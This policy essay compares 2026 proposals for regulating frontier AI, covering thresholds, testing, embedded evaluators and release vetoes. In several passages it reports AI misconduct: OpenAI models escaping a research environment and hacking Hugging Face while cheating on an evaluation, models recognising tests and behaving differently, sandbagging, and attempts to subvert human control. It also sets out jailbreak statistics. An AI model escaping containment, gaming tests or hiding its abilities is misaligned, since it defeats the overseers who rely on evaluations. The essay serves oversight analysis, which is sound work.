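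Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, leaves a bigger gap. Suppose the same model generates 5 trillion tokens and a "student" with 20 billion parameters is trained on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even if the regulator adds the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the stronger model, or "teacher", used to generate the text, the total is only about a quarter of Anthropic's threshold. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it can be far better than a model of the same size trained on ordinary text. A regulator could also add the compute used to train the teacher, but then it would cover many harmless small models. Anthropic wants a channel for developers to report unauthorised distillation of their models. That would help the government find out about copying, but it would not bring the copies under the rules.

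Better training methods also lower the compute needed for a given ability. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and a model with that ability would no longer exceed Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic expects a similar decline and would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. ARI would also have the regulator adjust the compute threshold on a fixed cycle.

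The FRONTIER Act handles this badly because it lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. The regulator must set thresholds that cover the models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, with a review at least every two years. The power to raise them addresses Sacks's worry, since cheaper chips will bring ordinary companies over a fixed threshold. But if better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, the threshold may need to come down, and only Congress could lower it.

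### Drawing the line by capability

Hassabis would class a model as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, regardless of compute, and its developer would be a "Frontier Lab". The Standards Body would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. A distilled model would qualify if it scored high enough, however little compute its training used. President Trump's executive order also uses benchmarks, but they are classified and measure only cyber capability.

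Companies can manipulate their benchmark scores in either direction. A developer that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could train its model to fail the relevant questions, or run the test with no tools and very little reasoning time. Another developer might want the label, which Hassabis thinks would carry "significant prestige", and could raise its score by training on questions like those in the test. Hassabis proposes that the Standards Body eventually write its own tests and keep them from the companies. This would make it much harder to train for the test, but a company could still make its model underperform on purpose. To catch that, the testers would have to run the model themselves, with their own choice of tools and reasoning time, and try to recover the hidden ability through further training.

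Benchmarks also stop distinguishing the strongest models from the rest once every new model scores 95% or more. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first and replacing those that have become too easy.

He does not settle whether the threshold should rise with the leading models or stay at a fixed level of danger. Suppose only three models in the world can match Heron at finding software flaws this year, and a hundred can in 2028. If the threshold rises with the frontier, most of those hundred will be exempt, though each can still attack a power station whose operator has not repaired its software. If the threshold stays fixed, the Standards Body must test a hundred models instead of a handful.

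The fixed level makes more sense for a safety regulator, perhaps with a quicker test for models whose abilities are already familiar. Amodei described something similar in a post on X in August. He wants rigorous tests at the frontier and lighter ones for models behind it, partly because this would help smaller companies catch up.

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but can't use benchmarks to measure a model's abilities until there is a model to test. A regulator that wanted to check a company's security before a large training run would therefore need a compute threshold, or some other measure available early.

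The sensible design is to use compute to decide which developers must report and submit to testing, and then use the test results to decide which models need stricter treatment. A benchmark could also bring in strong models that fall below the compute threshold. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a capability-based definition, with technical help from CAISI. Anthropic says a capability-based threshold may eventually make sense. OpenAI has specified less. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for being much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to define the thresholds.

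| Proposal | Which models | Which companies | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ training FLOP | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development | An agency reviews the criteria at least yearly |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Any size for basic duties; heavier duties depend on both revenue and spending | The regulator can only raise the thresholds |
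| ARI | At least 10²⁶ training FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | The regulator reviews the number and later adopts a capability definition |
| Hassabis | Scores above set levels on benchmarks | Any size | The Standards Body updates the benchmarks regularly |

### Models that stay inside the company

Both stages of Hassabis's plan depend on a model's release, so a developer could avoid them by keeping the model for its own use.

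An unreleased model can still do harm. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest models have become too dangerous to release. If those employees are right and the companies hold these models back, a rule that applies only at release won't cover some of the most dangerous models.

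Under Anthropic's framework, a developer's six-monthly risk report would have to cover every model it offers to customers, plus any model used internally that is "substantially riskier". The developer would make that comparison itself, but the outside evaluator could challenge it. ARI's simpler proposal is to define "deployment" to include internal use. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, but separately requires large developers to have procedures for deciding on internal use and to report catastrophic risks from that use.

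Anthropic has since gone further. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that its draft bill would let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Zvi quotes this statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and calls the change a big improvement, though he considers the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. He adds that the idea would have had no chance before the Hugging Face attack.

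### Open-weight models and small customised ones

Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed frontier models. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. But the same test gives much less protection once anyone can download the model.

If Heron's developer runs the model on its own computers, it can repair the hole in the safeguards for every user at once. If the developer has published the weights, a repair reaches only users who download the new version, and an attacker will keep the old one. Users can also train the refusals out of a downloaded model, often cheaply. Testers should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do with its safeguards removed. This makes the test harder to pass, and open-weight developers will probably call it unfair, but a tester who relied on the refusals would be measuring a protection that any user can remove.

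Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, takes the opposite view. He argues that security comes from broad access and not from technological barriers, TechCentral reports. His argument has some merit for cyberattacks, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because protecting people from a pathogen takes much longer than patching software.

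Sacks raised a different objection to Amodei's November plan. He wrote that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of regulation, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that this "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. A company might, for example, fine-tune an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters on a billion tokens of its own documents. It would stop doing this if it had to hire an evaluator and write a risk report each time.

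One reply is that the rules would not apply to that fine-tuning, because it takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Anthropic's threshold. Most companies doing it would also fall below the financial thresholds. Amodei says the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost.

Sacks's objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which counts the compute used in the original training run as well as in any later modification. Suppose a five-person firm fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and sells the result. The wording is unclear about whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model, and the lowest tier doesn't exempt small companies. So the firm might have to publish a report on risks it can't measure. Congress could fix this by counting only the compute that the firm itself used.

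Amodei has a harder time answering safety advocates, who, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Exempting small models answers Sacks's complaint about costs but doesn't reduce this risk. The best time to address it is before the original developer publishes the model. If testers fine-tune the base model for harmful purposes and find that it still can't do much damage, the thousands of companies that later adapt it need no review of their own. This works only if the regulator has authority over the original developer.

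### Foreign developers

Many leading open-weight models come from China. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what users see on a website). It did so at roughly 40% lower cost, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

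In principle, an American law can cover a Chinese company such as Moonshot. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and Hassabis would include frontier models from every country. But an American regulator may be unable to find out how much compute the company used or how much it spent on research. Moonshot might also fall below the money thresholds in a proposal like Anthropic's, however good its model was. A capability test works better here because the regulator can run it on any model it can obtain.

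The regulator would have to rely on access to the American market to enforce the result. Congress could bar an untested Chinese model from sale in the United States, forbid American cloud companies to host it, and keep federal agencies and their contractors from using it. The regulator could also fine a developer with American assets. These measures would matter to a company that wanted American banks and hospitals as customers, and Hassabis's "Frontier Lab" label might help it win them.

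Restrictions on market access do much less once a model's weights are public. An American business that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own machines has no need to deal with the developer, so the regulator would have to find and police each user. Large companies, which are the lesser concern, would mostly obey a ban, but a criminal group planning a cyberattack would ignore it and could get the files from a server abroad.

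Sacks argues more broadly that a regulator, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, which "will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that China already has some stricter AI laws than the United States, on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. These laws show that China is willing to regulate AI, but neither requires the kind of testing that American developers would face. Kahn also suggests that Congress could exempt models built for national security, though he thinks this is probably a bad idea.

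American models are still worth testing even though an American body can't stop a Chinese release. Heron would be just as dangerous if Kimi did not exist. When foreign weights appeared, the body could also download them, test them without anyone's permission and tell power companies and software makers which flaws to repair first. It would be racing attackers who had the same files, because it could start only after the release.

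## Testing models and inspecting companies

Testers can download an open-weight model and examine all of it, but Heron's weights stay on the developer's computers, so outsiders can examine only what the company or the law allows. The 2026 proposals also assume that good tests exist. In 2024 Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluation non-profit METR, warned that policymakers might be relying on safety tests nobody had built yet, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4 the year before. Testers can now measure some dangers quite well but can hardly measure others.

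### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose Heron's developer hands the model to a testing body 30 days before release. The testers must first settle what access they get. With the version that customers will use, they can ask questions and record the answers. They learn more from a copy without safeguards, like those that developers often give CAISI. They learn still more if they can also read the model's intermediate reasoning, train it further, or examine checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. Each extra permission makes the model a little easier to steal, so a company can have an honest reason to resist.

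Next they choose the tests. A large set of short tasks is good for comparing models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results don't show whether Astra could get through a whole company's defences, where an attacker has to link dozens of steps and recover from mistakes. Testers need longer exercises for that. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that scores can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the test arranges the options.

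The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They give Heron hacking tools, a place to run code and a budget of many millions of tokens, and they run each exercise several times. If Heron fails because a tool crashed, they repair the tool and rerun the exercise. If it seems to be holding back, they can train it on worked examples of the task. This work is laborious, but criminals who got hold of Heron would have months to do the same, and a tester who stopped after a single attempt without these steps would underestimate what they could do with it.

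Testers separately check whether Heron's safeguards keep ordinary users away from these abilities. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing or staging a request so that the model complies with something it should refuse. The maintenance story that works on Heron is an example. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or nearly 60%. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. Testers should therefore attack the whole system, including the monitoring, and measure how long they go unnoticed.

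Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it helps with harmful ones. A model that refused everything would pass a test that used only harmful requests, but it would be useless to the engineers who maintain power stations. Anthropic also recommends testing models in long conversations, because people often extract dangerous material a little at a time, and a model that responds safely to the first message may not do so by the fifth.

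Finally, the testers write a full report for the developer and the regulator. It includes the jailbreaks, so that the developer can fix them and the testers can try again, but the public version has to leave them out. Both versions should state how much access the testers had and what they had no time to try, because finding nothing after two days with the customer version of the model means very little. The proposals differ on what should happen if the findings are bad.

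### What to test for

Cyberattacks are the easiest of Amodei's four areas to test. A computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network worked, and nobody gets hurt if the simulation is properly sealed off.

A model's ability to help make biological weapons is much harder to test, because no responsible tester will let it help make a pathogen to see whether it works. Testers instead ask the model questions written by virologists, check whether it can spot the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or compare novices who have its help with novices who don't. A model that answers well may be less dangerous than it seems, because laboratory work also takes materials and practical skill. A trial with people gives better evidence but can take months, too long for a 30-day review.

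Tests for loss of control have to cover what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive or work against their developers, is now trying this at OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says its team will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Much of the evidence on training and internal use exists only inside the company.

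Automated research is a fact about a company more than about a model. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR tried to measure it by analysing internal data from Anthropic and interviewing its staff for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, a figure no one could have produced by testing a finished model for a month. It could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the reason, and its best guess was that most of the speed-up came from AI itself. But the twofold estimate may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

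Hassabis also starts with cyber and biological threats. He would add tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety guardrails. These tests cover part of Amodei's third area. Hassabis has no separate test for automated research, though he expects self-improving systems to need strong safeguards. His list also includes good practices, such as digitally watermarking AI-generated images and having models reason in text that people can read. Watermarks have little to do with catastrophe, but readable reasoning is one of the few ways to catch a model planning something it doesn't disclose in its answer.

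To stop developers from training for the tests, Hassabis would eventually have the Standards Body use "held-out" tests that developers have not seen. But if the testers run a test on a developer's servers, the developer can record every question, so the test is no longer secret after its first use. The testers therefore need their own secure computers or a steady supply of new questions.

Hassabis proposes updating the tests every quarter. That schedule is reasonable for short questions but very fast for realistic exercises, as the British government found in December.

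### The British test of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt.

The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate sections for office work, administration and research. AISI built the network with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in its earlier exercises, but not in Zero Energy. The models began with a computer on the network and no passwords. Their only instruction was to gain control of the research section, according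 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). To succeed, they had to do original security research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

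Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of ability. If the true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, a perfect score would occur less than one time in twenty. In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat one of AISI's older exercises, a small and weakly defended network, but AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The December test goes a good way towards answering that question for the Astra models. AISI also considered the test to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, for example, invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

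Several features of the test made the attack easier. Nobody was defending the network, although automated protection was running on its computers. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start inside it.

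The result could also understate the danger. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they did in the test, and that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the test doesn't show whether a paying customer could get Astra to do this. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he told British organisations to reassess their defences.

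At those prices, running a model a dozen times costs around $2,000. The five months of skilled work cost more, and the exercise was out of date as soon as a model solved it. A regulator that wanted to rank next year's models would already have to be building the next exercise.

Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. AISI has had to investigate an incident during one of its own exercises, which put seven models through 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI kept Zero Energy off the internet entirely. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access after incidents of its own. A regulator with dozens of unguarded models on its computers would need containment rules at least as strict as those it imposed on companies.

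### Who should do the testing

Zero Energy is a good argument for a government tester. AISI could draw on the country's cyber defence agency, had no product to sell, and published a result that showed its own forecast was wrong. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, the American equivalent. Khan thinks computing power is the smaller problem, because running a model takes far less of it than training one. The agency would struggle more to set up classified computers and to hire experts, whom AI companies can pay much better. Many of those experts would come from the companies whose models they would test.

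Hassabis would use the Department of Energy's national laboratories for tests that involve national security. Their staff include nuclear weapons scientists with security clearances. Using them makes sense where the test questions are secret, since a private firm can't check whether a model knows how to build a warhead without knowing the answer. The laboratories have no obvious advantage in testing for ordinary jailbreaks. But Khan points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring the laboratories' expertise into AI testing don't yet exist in usable form.

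Amodei's "regulatory markets" would use private firms as regulators. The idea comes from a 2019 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed that a government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would inspect their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

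Competition among private evaluators could produce better tests than a single agency would, and firms can pay market salaries. But the government needs an outcome it can measure. With self-driving cars, it could compare private regulators by their clients' crashes per million miles. It couldn't compare evaluators this way for the rare and extreme harms that Amodei cares about most, such as engineered pandemics, so it would have to judge their methods. That takes much of the expertise the government was hoping to get from private firms.

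There may be too little work to sustain a market for private assessors. The federal government uses licensed private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. There are few enough frontier developers for the government team that Khan suggests to handle, though she accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might make sense as the number of models grows.

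Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint applies no matter who does the testing. The blueprint's evaluations, audits and public reports all depend on methods and qualified assessors that don't exist yet. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, two of the blueprint's main subjects. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods for measuring self-improvement together with developers and others. Khan objects that the companies being measured would then help decide what counts as dangerous, regardless of the law. She would let industry contribute, but the public body would write the final methods, publish them and have outsiders validate them.

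Khan is right about the order of work, and the objection also applies to Anthropic's framework. Hassabis partly avoids it because his tests would become compulsory only after they have been shown to work. But a law needn't wait until tests are ready in all four areas. Despite its flaws, Zero Energy shows that a government can already run a meaningful cyber test, so a law could require that test first and add the others as methods improve.

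### Evaluators inside the company

Testers who spend a month with a finished model can't tell whether staff followed the company's safety rules while training it. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.

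He cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. They review loan files and internal risk reports, meet managers and tell the bank what to fix. Federal law lets them examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most of their findings stay confidential. Banks don't always fix the problems that supervisors find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

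Anthropic committed to the plan immediately, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, then signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes objections to the independence of Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Accenture, a consulting firm that was already a business partner and that Anthropic would pay directly.

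On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which takes no payment for its assessments. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still have METR remove material such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do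 narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams backed by decades of practice. He is right that six people can't check everything, but they can investigate a few important claims in depth. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows that a small team with good data can tell the public something new.

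That estimate also shows that the terms of a review affect what the public can learn from it. METR had begun the work in August. For its November review of automated research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a METR statement that some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk did not appear in public. Readers know that these findings are missing, but they have to trust METR about what they meant.

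OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and may explain publicly what it could not examine.

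Apollo has less freedom to talk to OpenAI's staff than an employee would. It can talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

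In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems fair. The restriction on conversations matters most, because an inspector often learns where to look from someone the company didn't think to put forward. A bank examiner doesn't need the bank's permission to ask a question. Both AI companies can also still end their arrangements at any time.

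### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The first substantial result came from an older and more limited arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, without the access that Anthropic had just announced. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

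Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk from the company's models was low as of July 2026. It argues that the models probably can't do much serious harm without someone noticing. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little damage, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what remained.

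Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or on Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. They had only the report, so they couldn't check its evidence by reading the logs or rerunning the experiments.

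METR's agreement that the risk is low offers less reassurance about future models, because it relies on the limited capability of current ones. If the next models are strong enough to do serious damage, the case for their safety will have to rest on alignment and monitoring, the parts that METR found least convincing.

METR's reviews of automated research also suggest that access to internal data helps outside reviewers. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported the claim that the risk was very low. METR had far more internal data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but added that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning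 threshold. An outsider could hardly have reached that second finding from the public report alone.

### What a passed test leaves open

A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed in another setting, with other tools or more time. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but it might have with a skilled human's help. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

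Even when everything works as intended, testing can show only that a model's failure rate is probably below some limit. Suppose testers send Heron 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the testers can be 95% confident only that Heron fails less than about three times in a thousand. A million such requests from the public could still produce about 3,000 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but attackers deliberately look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

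Running more tests doesn't help if a model behaves differently when tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models recognised an evaluation in some situations and changed their behaviour, and that they may do so more consistently than its researchers can detect. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities, because a person told it to or because a poor score would mean lighter monitoring.

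These problems affect some tests more than others. Sandbagging can't explain a success, so the Astra result would stand even if the models had known that Zero Energy was an exercise. When a model fails, sandbagging is a possible explanation, though further training on the task will often bring out a hidden ability. Tests of inclination are affected most. If a model behaves well when it knows that someone is watching, that is weak evidence of what it would do unwatched, and testers have no equivalent of further training to settle the question.

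Testers can make their exercises more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, or study its internal workings, as Goodfire is doing at OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can also look at what models did during months of ordinary work inside the company, when there was no test to recognise. That is probably the best available evidence of what models are inclined to do, and a good reason to insist on real access to logs and staff. It still isn't proof. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its report that some kinds of misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances, and those may not arise in months of ordinary work.

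## The power to block a release

No test can prove that Heron is safe, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for it to go on sale. The 2026 plans differ on who should decide. In June and July 2026, before any of the proposed bodies existed, the US government intervened over models from two companies.

### From a published finding to a recall

A regulator's mildest response to a bad test result is to publish it. It can also recommend a repair. A stronger regulator can delay the release for a fixed time while testers finish or the company fixes the safeguards. An even stronger one can refuse permission until the model passes. The last power is recall, the withdrawal of a model that customers already use.

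OpenAI's plan is relatively mild. The developer must wait for CAISI's evaluation or the legal deadline, whichever comes first, and then decides for itself whether to release the model. Hassabis would begin with a voluntary delay of up to 30 days and later add the power to refuse a release. He proposes only that companies work with the Standards Body to fix dangerous flaws found after release, and he doesn't mention recall.

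Amodei wants the regulator to have the powers of refusal and recall from the start, and acknowledges that this goes beyond current law and the bills then before Congress. He would limit these powers to his four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An agency could then stop Heron because it helps people attack power stations, but not because officials dislike its politics or fear for programmers' jobs.

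Amodei argues for a veto because disclosure doesn't stop a company from selling a model it knows to be dangerous. OpenAI stresses that CAISI is a young institution and should take on duties only as it gets the staff and money for them. OpenAI also wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them, and prefers several sources of expertise to a "single institutional gatekeeper".

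These are good reasons to wait before giving CAISI a veto but weaker reasons never to give it one, and OpenAI doesn't list a veto among the duties CAISI might take on later. OpenAI also argues in its blueprint that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards. It could reply that it would only make decisions within rules set by Congress, but it would still be judging whether a known danger is acceptable. Hassabis also worries that the tests are immature, but he concludes that the veto should follow once they work.

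CAISI could also lose the power to publish. In June, administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI went on testing models internally. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported. OpenAI's plan partly allows for this, because the developer would have to disclose the findings. But if the developer described them too favorably, CAISI couldn't publish a correction.

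### How Washington withdrew Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

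On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Cloud services sign up customers with little more than an email address, as the think tank R Street points out, and don't ask their nationality. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

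*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the cause. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a serious way round Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor, known flaws. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

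Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Commerce relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will use it. Commerce had never before used such a letter to cut off all foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent these letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China.

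The harder legal question is whether a customer who types a question and gets an answer has received an export. The customer never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls don't cover it. The government could answer that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the regulations exempt ordinary compiled software even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. On 23 June one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order.

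On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos to American organisations named in an annex to a second letter, Tech Policy Press reported. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding work more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. DW reported that, in a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary justified the decision by citing Anthropic's promises, which included looking for security risks and dealing with them.

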